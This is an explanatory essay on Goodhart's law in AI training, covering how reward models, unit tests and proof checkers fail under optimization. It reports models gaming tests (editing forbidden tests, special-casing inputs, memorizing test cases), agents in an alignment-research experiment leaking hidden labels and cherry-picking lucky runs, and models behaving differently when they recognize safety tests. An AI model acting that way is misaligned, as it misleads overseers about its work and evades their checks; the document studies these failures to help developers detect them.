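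Other works use "weak" and "strong" differently. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call the effect weak when the correlation between metric and property among top scorers is near zero, and strong when it is negative. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) follows them. The faulty reward model is a weak case in the 2025 paper's sense because honesty returns to its average, not its minimum.

In the normal example, which is benign, the correlation is 0.89 across all systems but only about 0.53 among the top 1% of scorers. It falls because their scores are bunched just above the threshold and most of the remaining differences in the property are unrelated to the score. The selected systems still have more of the property on average, so a falling correlation is an unreliable sign that optimization has stopped working. *Better Call Reward* (2026), a study of reward hacking in legal reasoning models, proposes tracking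 the correlation between proxy and true reward over a moving window of training, and treats a drift towards zero as a sign of Goodhart's law. In a benign case, this could stop a training run that was still improving the model, so a developer should also track the average true reward.

### When the error depends on the property

Assuming independence makes proofs easier, but Kwa and colleagues concede that the assumption seems to fail in practice. For example, dishonest chatbots may be better at impressing raters than honest ones.

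Some dependence is harmless. If the property and the error are jointly normal with covariance c, the expected property becomes

score × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c).

With variances of 1 and 0.25 as before, a covariance of 0.25 lowers the expected property from 0.8 to about 0.71 of the score, because better systems then tend to have errors that inflate their scores more. A covariance of −0.25 raises it to equal the score. Majka and El-Mhamdi state the result for a property whose variance exceeds the error's, but the result only requires a + c to be positive. Since a + c is the covariance between the property and the score, a metric in the jointly normal model that starts out positively correlated with its property never becomes harmful to optimize.

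Joint normality assumes that errors are equally spread out at every level of the property. Without that, normal errors can do as much damage as heavy-tailed ones. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, consider answers that are either correct or wrong. Correct answers have the higher average score, but the scores of wrong answers vary more. The highest of n normal draws lies roughly √(2 log n) standard deviations above the average, so the best wrong answer catches up with the best correct one at around

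n = exp( (difference in averages)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²) ).

If correct answers score 1 higher on average, and the standard deviations are 1 for correct answers and 1.3 for wrong ones, the crossover comes at about 260 answers. If the standard deviation for wrong answers is 1.1 instead, the crossover comes at about 5 × 10²¹ answers, which no developer will reach. When Yano and colleagues scored answers to mathematics and programming problems with six real reward models, correct answers had higher averages, but wrong answers often had the larger variance.

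Gui and colleagues proved a similar result for a property that varies continuously. When errors are normally distributed and selection is extreme, the selected candidate's expected property value approaches the level at which errors vary most. If that level is below average, selection does worse than choosing at random. In one simulation where this began to happen, the proxy still ranked about 83% of pairs correctly.

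Greater accuracy can even hurt if it comes in the wrong place. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, the property is normal with variance 1. The error is normal with variance 4 when the property lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. If the error had variance 4 everywhere, the expected property would be a fifth of the score and would rise without limit. But because the metric is exact for excellent systems, they get no lucky errors, and nearly every extreme score comes from a mediocre system. The expected property then settles at 1. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but among the mediocre systems those closest to 1 need the least luck, and they dominate as the threshold rises.)

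A heavy-tailed error that favours bad systems produces the strong case. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's example, the property averages 1 and cannot fall below 0, and the systems with the least of it tend to get the largest errors. If the chance of an error above x is 1/x², systems that score above 30 have an average property of about 0.001. With a lighter tail of 1/x³, the average is about 0.00004, because an error of that size now requires an even lower property. El-Mhamdi and Hoang built a case where the property has no lower limit and its expected value falls towards minus infinity. The error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the property, but its tail is thickest for the worst systems. A metric can therefore be unbiased and equally noisy everywhere and still lead a developer to the worst outcomes.

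### Extremal failure

In regressional failure the winner is lucky. In extremal failure the metric is systematically wrong about a whole region that optimization reaches. Suppose the answers that the company's raters saw contained between zero and two admissions of doubt, and that more admissions went with more honesty. The reward model learns to give one point per admission, so that

score = x and property = x − 0.05x²,

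where x is the number of admissions. Between 0 and 2 the correlation is above 0.999. But the property peaks at 5, when there are 10 admissions, and is back at 0 when there are 20. The score is 20 by then, and the chatbot doubts everything it says.

Manheim and Garrabrant call this model insufficiency, because one relationship holds throughout but the data covered too little of it to reveal its shape. They distinguish it from a change of regime, in which the relationship changes at some boundary. One of their examples is a gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds the speed it was designed for. Similarly, a rater may be able to check easy claims but judge difficult ones only by their tone. Suppose the property equals the score up to 5, and equals the score minus 4 above 5. Raising the score from 4.9 to 5.1 then lowers the property from 4.9 to 1.1, and nobody could have predicted the drop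 from data below 5.

More raters would not help in either example, because the error does not average out. The developer needs gold measurements at several stages of optimization, including at the highest scores reached so far. Under best-of-n selection, the developer can also use these measurements to decide when to stop. Gui and colleagues proved that if the expected value of the property first rises and then falls with an answer's rank by score, its expected value under best-of-n selection also has a single peak as n grows, so the developer can safely stop at the first real decline. If the curve may turn more than once, an early dip is weaker evidence that the highest point has passed.

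### Causal and adversarial failure

Causal failure can begin with the first small step of optimization, at ordinary scores. A chatbot that has checked its claims can cite sources for them, so citations may correlate with honesty in the answers that raters first see. If a developer trains the chatbot to add citations, the score rises whether or not the chatbot checks anything. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish three places where someone might intervene: the metric, a link between the property and the metric, and a shared cause of both. Acting on a shared cause can improve both but can also weaken the correlation between them. For example, a teacher who trains general test-taking skills may raise pupils' marks on two exams, but the marks on one then become a poorer guide to the marks on the other. Even a very strong correlation in existing data cannot show whether the developer's way of raising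 the score also raises the property, so the evidence has to come from an experiment.

Adversarial failure involves another party with aims of its own, such as an attacker, a company selling a model, or the model itself. A model that could recognize a safety test might refuse harmful requests during the test and help with them elsewhere. An adversary can also exploit any of the other failures, so an error that affects one ordinary answer in 10,000 may appear in every answer once someone learns how to trigger it. Estimates of how often rare errors occur in ordinary answers are then a poor guide to the risk. The developer should ask who benefits from a high score, what they know about the metric and what they can change. Useful evidence includes adaptive attacks, which testers redesign for the system under test, and comparisons of a model's behaviour in situations that it can and cannot recognize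 as tests.

### Using the checklist before optimization

The mathematics is most useful to a developer who knows the tail of the error, but few developers know it before they optimize. Kwa and colleagues used two open reward models to score tens of thousands of random or model-written texts. Most of the score distributions looked roughly normal, and a direct search for texts with extreme scores found only small gains. These results suggest that the models' errors are light-tailed, but there could still be faults too rare for the samples to reveal. The results also don't show whether the errors depend on the property being measured. Kwa and colleagues suspect that such dependence explains why other researchers had seen reward models overoptimized.

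A longer test may only postpone the problem. In simulations by Gui and colleagues with one heavy-tailed error (a Student's t distribution with 30 degrees of freedom), results improved steadily up to the best of 512 answers, the largest number they tried. In theory, the gains must eventually disappear. They conclude that no test on a finite pool of answers can certify selection from a larger pool.

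Labelled data can still catch failures within the range that a developer plans to use. Gui and colleagues tested 13 real reward models on five tasks, with 32 answers to each prompt. In 6 of the 65 model-task combinations, all in code generation, the top-scoring eighth of answers were correct less often than the average answer. One reward model did best when choosing between only two programs. For three others, choosing a program at random beat choosing by score, by up to 17 percentage points. Ordinary ranking accuracy predicted these failures about as well as the paper's own measure of the tail.

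Both predictors required knowing which answers were correct, which developers often don't know when they are measuring honesty. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) instead estimates the shape of the score's tail for each prompt and uses it to decide how aggressively to select. But the score's tail combines the tails of the property and the error. In Gui and colleagues' data, a simpler measure based only on the spread of top scores predicted failures worse than guessing.

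After a failure, the developer may not know which of the four kinds it was. Ulurmak and Kurban call the categories "candidate analogues, not diagnoses" when applied to language models. They distinguish four levels of evidence: a symptom, an association between the symptom and repeated selection, an experiment that varies the optimization and measures both the score and the property, and an account of the mechanism that survives competing tests. In their view, only the last two justify causal claims.

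Growing verbosity could be a causal or an extremal failure. Ulurmak and Kurban list it as possibly causal, meaning that length raises the score without making an answer better. It would be extremal if somewhat longer answers are better but training has gone too far. To find out, a developer could lengthen ordinary answers slightly and check whether the score and experts' ratings of quality rise. If only the score rises, the failure is causal, and the developer needs a metric that ignores length. If both rise, limiting the optimization may be enough.

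## Whether raising the metric raises the property

A company might notice that its chatbot's better answers tend to be longer, and use length as an easily measured proxy for quality. Whether training the chatbot to write longer answers would also improve them depends on why length and quality are correlated, which the correlation alone doesn't show.

### One correlation, three causal arrangements

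If length and quality are both normally distributed with a correlation of 0.7, any of three causal arrangements could produce exactly the same data.

| Arrangement | Why longer answers are better | Effect on quality of forcing length up by one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Length and quality share a cause | More research makes an answer both longer and better | None |
| Quality causes length | A good answer covers more points, which takes more words | None |
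| Length causes quality | Extra room lets the chatbot add steps and examples | Up by 0.7 standard deviations |

In the first two arrangements, training could still improve quality if it increased length through more research or better coverage. But padding that adds the same length raises the score just as much.

The three arrangements give the same result if the company only picks longer answers from those the chatbot already writes. In each, an answer one standard deviation longer is on average 0.7 standard deviations better. Good results from best-of-n selection therefore don't show that training on the same score is safe.

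A reward model can pick up a preference for length even if its raters have none. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) simulates a case in which a hidden variable, user engagement, raises both the quality of an answer and its length. Human preference depends only on quality, but the reward model sees quality through a noisy measurement. If preference is twice the quality, and engagement and each independent source of variation have variance 1, the best linear prediction is

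predicted preference = 1.2 × measured quality + 0.4 × length.

Length gets a positive weight because it provides information about quality that the noisy measurement misses. If quality were measured exactly, length would get zero weight. More data of the same kind would not remove the error, and every unit of padding would still add 0.4 to the score.

General ability may be a shared cause of safety scores. Wang and colleagues found that models with more academic knowledge did better on multi-step retail tasks (a correlation of 0.60) but were less likely to avoid blackmail or leaking in fictional scenarios (−0.44). A developer who raised a safety score by building a more capable model could not assume that other safety properties would also improve.

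In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the reward gained in reinforcement learning came from longer answers. They compared reward scores before and after training among answers of similar length. On WebGPT's question-answering data, the average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens (word fragments), and only 2% of the reward gain remained when length was held roughly constant. The figure was 27% for a set of conversations and 53% for technical questions, where the answers were already near the length limit.

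### Scores that reward the right effort

Strategic classification is the study of how people or systems respond to a rule that scores them. In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (2018), Kleinberg and Raghavan worked out when a score can induce improvement instead of gaming. In their model, an agent divides a fixed amount of effort among several actions. The evaluator sees only measurements that the actions raise, and combines them into a score that rises with them.

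In one example, a student can study, cheat on a test or copy homework. A unit of effort spent studying adds 2 to both the test and homework marks, while a unit of cheating adds 3 to the test mark alone and a unit of copying adds 3 to the homework mark alone. Studying raises either mark more slowly, but matching one unit of it on both marks takes two thirds of a unit of cheating and two thirds of a unit of copying, or four thirds of a unit in total. A teacher who weights the two marks properly can therefore make studying the student's best choice.

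Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that a score of this kind can induce the desired action only if no mix of other actions can match every measurement with less effort. When that condition holds, a weighted sum of the measurements will induce the action.

The theory also applies to a chatbot in training. The chatbot doesn't plan its effort, but it has limited space and computing time for each answer, and training reinforces whatever use of them raises the score most. Suppose a unit of effort spent checking facts adds 1 point to the company's honesty score, while a unit spent adding confident-sounding citations adds 3. Training then favours citations. Rescaling the score would not help, because a unit of citations would still add three times as much as a unit of checking.

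Suppose the company also audits the chatbot by looking up a sample of its claims. Each unit of checking adds 3 to the audit result, and citations add nothing.

| Use of 10 units of effort | Honesty score | Audit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on checking | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Half on each | 20 | 15 | 35 |
| All on citations | 30 | 0 | 30 |

Training now favors checking over citations, although the honesty score still rewards citations three times as much. This holds only if the audit has enough weight. If the audit counts w times as much as the honesty score, a unit of checking scores 1 + 3w and a unit of citations scores 3, so w must exceed two thirds. With a weight of one half, training would go back to favoring citations.

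How much real raters reward unsupported citations seems to depend on who they are. *Search Arena* (2025) studied users comparing AI systems that search the web, and estimated that irrelevant citations were positively associated with preference almost as strongly (0.27) as supporting ones (0.29). *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) analysed the choices of 102 researchers who could open the cited sources. After adjusting for length, content and the diversity of sources, it found that these experts were less likely to choose an answer with more citations. Both results are correlational, so they only suggest what a chatbot could gain from extra citations.

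### Why the designer needs causal knowledge

The worked example assumes that the company knows what each kind of effort does. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, showed that this kind of knowledge is necessary. They say a score induces improvement if the average value of the property rises when agents respond to it, and gaming otherwise. In their example, an employer scores job applicants on contributions to open-source software. Applicants who respond by contributing more will improve if contributing makes people better engineers, but if contributing is only a result of skill, their scores will rise and their skill won't.

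The proof supposes there is a procedure that takes data and a list of how hard each change is to make, and either returns a score that induces improvement or reports that none exists. The procedure is applied to two variables that have a direct causal link of unknown direction, where one is the property and agents can change only the other. If acting on a cause can always raise its effect on average, as the proof assumes, the procedure will return a score exactly when the changeable variable causes the property. Repeating this for every link would reveal the direction of each one, which observational data generally cannot do. So a company with only rated answers has no general method for designing a score that will improve its chatbot, and needs experiments or assumptions about causes.

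A good score doesn't have to use only causes of the property. In an example from Miller and colleagues, the score depends only on an effect of the property, yet agents still improve, because changing a cause and the effect together takes less effort than changing the effect alone. The effort each change takes therefore matters as much as the direction of causation.

### Changing the property and watching the metric

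The most direct test is to change the property and see whether the metric moves. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) does this for mathematical answers by changing a correct final answer to a wrong one, or a wrong one to the correct one, while leaving the rest of the solution unchanged. The reward should fall when the answer becomes wrong and rise when it becomes correct.

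Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, changed the question instead. Altering the question's numbers, which should make a correct solution wrong, changed the reward models' scores a great deal. Pairing the solution with an entirely different question changed the scores less, although the solution is then at least as wrong, and removing the question changed them least. When the reward model chose the best of 16 solutions, average accuracy across four test sets was 66.5% with the question and 66.1% without it. The results from removing the question are weaker evidence than those from swapping it, because a solution often reveals what the question was. Together, the results suggest that these reward models respond more to consistency than to correctness.

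*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) checked whether scores on its multiple-choice test of misalignment change when a model is made to act misaligned. GPT-5.2 chose the misaligned answer less than 1% of the time when told to be helpful, harmless and honest, and 99% of the time when told to pick what a misaligned AI would choose. Models fine-tuned to be broadly misaligned also scored much worse. The test therefore responds to misalignment that a model does not hide. But the 99% result also shows that GPT-5.2 could recognize nearly every misaligned answer, which is the ability a model would need to hide misalignment on the test.

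A metric that detects one fault can give a higher score to a system with another. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) planted faults in AI systems that imitate human users and checked whether measures of realism fell. One measure ranked the system without the fault above the faulty one in 99% of comparisons for one fault, but in only 13% when the fault was favouritism towards particular agents.

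### Raising the metric by several routes

Testers can also start from a suspected shortcut, such as length, and measure how much it raises the score. They can ask a language model to rewrite an answer so that only that feature changes, but rewriting tends to change other things too. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) solves this by rewriting twice. In one of its tests, a film review that began with a vowel was full of typing errors and scored −7.6. A rewrite that began with a consonant also corrected the errors and scored −5.6. Rewriting that version to begin with a vowel again left the score at −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites correctly shows that the opening letter has no effect, whereas comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests an effect of two points. The method works if the incidental changes are the same in both directions and their effect on the score is added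 to the feature's effect.

When Reber and colleagues applied their method to leading reward models, they found much smaller effects of length than a plain comparison of long and short answers gives. They suggest that reported "length bias" may be mostly an artifact. This is a useful correction, but it doesn't overturn Singhal and colleagues' finding, which came from other reward models and from what happened in training.

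A feature that raises the score is a problem only if it doesn't also raise the property. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used double rewriting to exaggerate five features of answers, and had three people judge each of 100 pairs per feature. Models preferred answers with lists 89.5% of the time, but the reward models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of those pairs, because people liked lists too. Across all five features, the disagreement rate was 39.4%.

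Reber and colleagues acknowledge that even their method doesn't show what training would do. Singhal and colleagues came closer by raising length in different ways and comparing the results with the original model's answers. The table gives the share of comparisons won, with average length in tokens in brackets.

| Method | WebGPT questions | Technical questions | Conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
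| Original model | 50% (100) | 50% (203) | 50% (59) |
| Choosing the longest of 8 answers | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |
| Training on length, with a KL penalty | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| Training on length, without a KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Training on a reward model | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |

Training on length alone nearly matched training on a reward model, so in some sense length did raise quality. But in the conversations it did so only when training included the KL penalty, and the longest answers were barely better than the originals. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty discouraged repetitive padding and so pushed the model towards more descriptive answers. The judges were AI models simulating human raters. These models may be biased towards length, but that would not explain why the longest answers did so poorly.

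### Cheaper paths to the same score

These tests can show that the property raises the metric, but not that nothing else raises it with less effort. In the fact-checking example, suppose the chatbot can also make its claims too vague to dispute in the audit, and that a unit of effort spent this way adds 6 to the audit result. A third of a unit of effort on citations plus half a unit on vagueness then raises both measurements as much as a full unit of fact-checking, with only five sixths of the effort. By Kleinberg and Raghavan's theorem, no weighting of the two measurements can then induce fact-checking, even though fact-checking still raises both.

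Vagueness is a realistic worry. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that reward models disagreed with people on more than half of the pairs that tested for vagueness, and they suggest that vague statements escape criticism because they are harder to prove false. *UNMASK* (2026) found that apologetic refusal wording predicted the preferred answer with perfect precision in the safety portion of RewardBench 2, a set of preference comparisons. A reward model trained on such data could learn to reward the apology itself, though *UNMASK* did not test whether any model had.

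Removing one way to inflate a score can also show that the score measures little else. When Singhal and colleagues balanced the WebGPT data to remove the advantage of longer answers, the reward model's correlation with length fell from 0.72 to −0.13, but its accuracy also fell, from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained reward models on examples that penalized the exaggerated features. General performance stayed competitive, but disagreement with human judgments fell only from 39.4% to 32.5%.

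The easiest way to raise the metric may not appear in the original data. Manheim and Garrabrant describe agents that respond to an incentive by finding a cause of the metric that was previously constant or unobserved. If none of the chatbot's early answers were deliberately vague, no analysis of those answers could show that vague answers pass the audit, and the company would have to think of testing vague answers before training produced them.

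## Exact checkers and what they certify

An exact checker is a program that decides without error whether an output meets a formally stated condition. For example, it can confirm that 17 × 23 equals 391 without anyone having to judge the answer. Proof checkers aim to do this for mathematical arguments, and answer matching does it for problems with a known solution. Unit tests do it for code by running a program on a chosen input and comparing the result with the expected one. Developers like to train on such checks because they don't depend on a rater, whom a model might learn to impress or who might let a vague answer pass.

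Exactness also protects selection. Suppose a model solves a problem in a fraction s of its attempts, and the checker wrongly accepts a fraction e of the failures. Among the accepted attempts, the share that really solve the problem is

s / (s + (1 − s) × e).

If e is zero, the share is 1 no matter how many attempts the developer draws. If e is one in 1,000, the share is 99% when the model solves the problem one time in ten, 50% when it solves it one time in 1,000, and 0.1% when it solves it one time in a million. A checker that works well on easy problems can therefore be nearly useless on hard ones.

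A developer needs more than a perfect checker. Suppose a developer asks a model for a program that sorts lists of numbers, runs the program on 100 lists, and checks that no number in any output is greater than the next.

| Requirement | How the sorting check can fail |
|---|---|
| The checker accepts only what meets the formal condition | Computers have a special "not a number" value, and any "greater than" comparison with it comes out false. The checker therefore accepts the sequence 3, "not a number", 1 |
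| The condition captures the intention | A program that always returns an empty list passes |
| The tested cases cover the domain | A program passes on the 100 lists and fails on longer ones |
| The system cannot reach the checker or its answers | A program changes the file in which the checker records its verdict |

### Proof checking

Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check, comes closest to meeting all four requirements. The user writes the theorem and its proof as code, and a core program called the kernel checks each step of the proof against Lean's logical rules. A single proof can cover every whole number, so nobody has to choose test cases.

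The kernel can still have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, and Lean accepted it. The conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding one when it is odd. de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, traces the error to a check that the kernel skipped for one unusual kind of definition. Anyone who exploited the gap could prove any statement, true or false. An independently written checker called nanoda did not have this bug, but a week-old copy accepted the disproof too because of an unrelated bug.

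Two checkers protect well against honest mistakes, since an accidental error is unlikely to trigger a bug in both. They protect less well against a search that rewards any accepted proof, because the search can find an expression that triggers both bugs. If the Collatz conjecture is true, s is zero for a disproof, and a developer who rewarded accepted disproofs would be training a model to find bugs. Kumar thought the timing of the two bugs was a coincidence but could not rule out that the model had seen the report about nanoda.

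These failures are rare, and Lean's developers had a fix within an hour of the report. An AI specialized in cybersecurity then found several more mistakes in the kernel, and nanoda caught all of them. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* treats unreviewed AI-generated proofs as potentially malicious and recommends checking them with comparator. Someone first writes a trusted file containing only the statement. Comparator then builds the submitted proof in an isolated environment, checks that its statement and definitions exactly match the trusted ones, and rejects any unapproved axioms. In its strictest mode, it runs several kernels. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), even comparator did not stop the July bug. *Can You Hear the Shape of a Lean Soundness Bug?* is a wager on whether a flawed AI proof of a significant result will pass comparator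 and then survive 48 hours of discussion among experienced Lean programmers.

### The statement and the intention

A kernel cannot check whether the statement is the one its author meant. Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives an example in two lines of code. Fermat's Last Theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. A natural way to write this in Lean also allows a, b and c to be zero, which makes the statement false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

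That slip does little harm, because nobody can prove a false statement with a sound kernel. A slip that makes the theorem too easy is worse. In February 2026 a user of Lean Zulip (2026), the language's discussion forum, presented a solution to a problem that a database had labelled an open research problem. Another user pointed out that the formal statement was a trivial bound already in the literature.

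Searching across many problems concentrates such slips among the ones that get solved. Suppose a developer has 1,000 formally stated open problems, and ten of them are trivial by mistake. If a model solves all ten and five of the other 990, two thirds of its solutions are to misstated problems.

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, about 45% of them with some Lean code. It has since withdrawn three, none of which had Lean code, over a sign error. The Xena Project found that for around 38 of the 290 theorems that came with code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One manuscript claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered more. Still, a reader who assumed that Lean had checked the main result whenever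 a paper came with code would be wrong about one time in eight.

Comparing a formal statement with what was intended is easy when the statement is short. But a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture needs more than 10,000 lines of definitions on top of Lean's trusted library. The company Axiom used AI to prove the classification of finite simple groups, and the meaning of that theorem depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions. The Xena Project had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully, and considers the proof the best evidence that they are right. This is reasonable because most random errors in a deep theorem would make it false and so unprovable. But the proof would not protect against errors that a model had an incentive to make, so a model rewarded for proofs should not write its own statements.

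Descriptions of a checked result can also overstate it. The website behind Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* audited 26 of its own Lean files. Six kernels accepted every file, but 13 statements on the site claimed more than the files proved.

When Lean accepts a proof translated from a written argument, it certifies that the theorem is true, but not that the written argument is sound. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, gave GPT-6 Astra a true theorem, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, with a wrong proof. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is −1 when x is 0. When asked to translate this argument into Lean, the model used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without flagging the change, and Lean accepted the result.

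Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches between the written proof and the Lean code in OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up in finite time. One estimate in the written proof needs four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean version needs five. They accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem, and they do not claim that the written proof is wrong. So a developer can safely use Lean to reward a model for proving theorems, but that reward does not train the model to explain them correctly.

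### Unit tests

Unit tests are a weaker case because they check only part of a program's behaviour. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, measured how readily models exploit them. The researchers altered tests from two coding benchmarks to contradict the written task, for example by demanding 3 where the description implied 2. They told the models to follow the description, so s was zero by design and every pass was a violation. With one expected result changed per task, GPT-5 passed 76% of tasks from real software projects and 2.9% of short programming puzzles. Some models edited the tests, which the instructions forbade, and others wrote code that treated the tested input as a special case.

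Small changes to the set-up greatly reduced cheating. On puzzles whose tests contradicted each other, a stricter prompt cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1%. On the matching software tasks, letting it report a faulty task to a human cut the rate from 54% to 9%, though the same option reduced cheating much less for Claude Opus 4.1. Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero but also lowered performance on the original, solvable tasks.

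These rates don't estimate how often models cheat in ordinary work, where they can succeed honestly. Models could solve the tasks in the *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) without cheating, and exploit rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Difficulty seems to matter a great deal. When Gui (2026) gave models hard problems in *Coding or Cheating?*, nearly every model tried to find answers in the environment, which contained none.

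A model can also game a test suite without modifying it. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 30 large tasks, such as building a database. The agents could see tests of each feature on its own, while hidden tests combined the same features as a real user would. Every model could pass nearly all the visible tests. The gap between visible and hidden pass rates was at most 21 percentage points on tasks under 10,000 lines of code, but reached 100 points on some tasks over 25,000 lines. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that had memorized the test inputs.

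Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap as reward hacking, which is too broad. An agent that tried to make the features work together and failed would leave the same gap, and weaker models did have larger gaps. The cause matters less to a developer deciding whether to train on the visible tests, because the pass rate is misleading either way.

A test suite with good coverage is still inadequate if it omits part of the request. Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026), in *Building to the Test*, asked two coding agents to rebuild an interactive table as a reusable library, meaning code that other programs can call. The 222 tests ran on a demonstration page, because a library has no observable behaviour until something uses it. In six runs without access to the tests, the agents built real but incomplete libraries that passed between 148 and 189 tests.

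In another 12 runs, the agents could run the tests and see which ones failed, but couldn't see the test code. Eleven of these runs scored 221 or 222. But in seven, the demonstration page had its own copy of at least one main function, and the library's version was unused or missing. When the researchers disabled the library's column-resizing code in one such run, all 29 resizing tests still passed. The tests were correct and the agents had not tampered with them, yet a page with a useless library scored higher than a real library with gaps. The experiment used only one task and two agents, so it can't show how common this is.

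Ma and colleagues prefer not to call the behaviour reward hacking, because the tests were valid. It would count under the definition in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026), which is an action that scores highly but that developers or users did not intend.

Human reviewers notice omissions of this kind. In a study described in The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports that the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. METR, which evaluates AI systems, cautions that the agents, unlike human developers, had no chance to revise their work after feedback.

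Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that a project's own tests may check for one particular change and so reject a correct solution that works differently. Training on such tests rewards a model for guessing what the original programmer did.

### Agents optimizing an alignment score

In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which AI agents did alignment research, trying to raise a score computed from correct answers. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had the agents work on training a strong model with only a weaker model's judgments. This problem stands in for people supervising future AI systems more capable than themselves.

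The weak model, with half a billion parameters, labelled which of two chat replies people would prefer. The agents had to find a way of training a model with four billion parameters on those imperfect labels. Their score was the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student's accuracy − weak teacher's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct labels − weak teacher's accuracy).

The student is the strong model after training on the weak labels, and "accuracy with correct labels" is the same model's accuracy after training on the true labels. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the strong model would reach 80% with correct labels, a student that reaches 75% has a PGR of 0.75.

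Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, working in parallel and sharing their findings, reached 0.97 in five days. This took 800 hours of combined agent time and cost about $18,000. Each agent began with a different, loosely worded research direction. Without those directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still reached almost three times the human score.

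The comparison somewhat overstates the agents' performance because they could submit predictions for scoring an unlimited number of times. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the test set had in effect become part of the search. Results on other tasks are therefore better evidence, and Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports them for two of the agents' methods.

| Method | Chat preferences (used in the search) | Judging mathematical answers | Judging code |
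|---|---|---|---|
| Best human-tuned | 0.23 | Not stated | About half the agents' best |
| Agents' best | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| Agents' second best | Not stated | 0.75 | Made results worse |

The best method clearly captured more than the quirks of one dataset. But one of the leading methods produced no statistically significant improvement when the researchers tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system. They tested only one idea and used a simple way of reading the model's preferences, so the limits of the trial may explain the result.

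The agents also tried to game the score in ways the researchers had not predicted. Some exploited patterns in the data. On the mathematics task, for instance, the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so an agent could ignore the weak teacher. On the coding task, agents ran the code to see whether it worked. Others repeated training with different random settings and kept the luckiest result, or used feedback from the scoring service to work out some of the hidden labels. Anthropic detected and disqualified these entries.

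The PGR was always calculated correctly. Running the code gave correct labels, but it bypassed the question of how to learn from a weak teacher, so the condition did not capture what was intended. The agents never had the labels, but the scoring service leaked information about the answers. Limiting the number of submissions helped only when the limit was around ten across hundreds of hours of work, because under looser limits the agents just used their submissions more carefully. A second test set with harder or different examples did not expose the data shortcuts, since the same patterns held there. Wen and colleagues recommend testing the agents' methods on entirely new datasets.

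In *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems*, Akhbari (2026) proposes describing the evaluator as a component of any automated research system, because reported gains depend on how closely the evaluator's score tracks true quality. The weak-to-strong study supports this, because its researchers had to keep repairing the evaluator while the agents worked.

### Safety properties that a program can check

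Exact checks suit properties that developers can define in terms of what a computer receives, sends or does. To test whether an assistant keeps data private, a developer can plant a random 128-bit string in the data and search the assistant's messages for it. Such a string is practically impossible to guess, so a match proves a leak. The absence of a match proves little, because the assistant could have encoded the string, for example by reversing it.

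Information-flow limits close that loophole by controlling where data can travel. The computer scientists Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer gave the standard definition, noninterference, in 1982. If a system's public output is f(secret, public input), then it protects the secret when

f(s, p) = f(s′, p) for all secrets s and s′ and every public input p.

If changing the private data never changes a system's output, the output cannot leak that data in any encoding. A developer can arrange this without understanding the model by using one copy that reads the data but cannot send messages and another that sends messages but never receives the data, with ordinary software keeping them apart. But an assistant that books a delivery has to give the courier the customer's address. Someone must then write an exception, and if it is badly worded, it lets other data out while every check still passes.

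| Property | What a program can check exactly | What the check leaves out |
|---|---|---|
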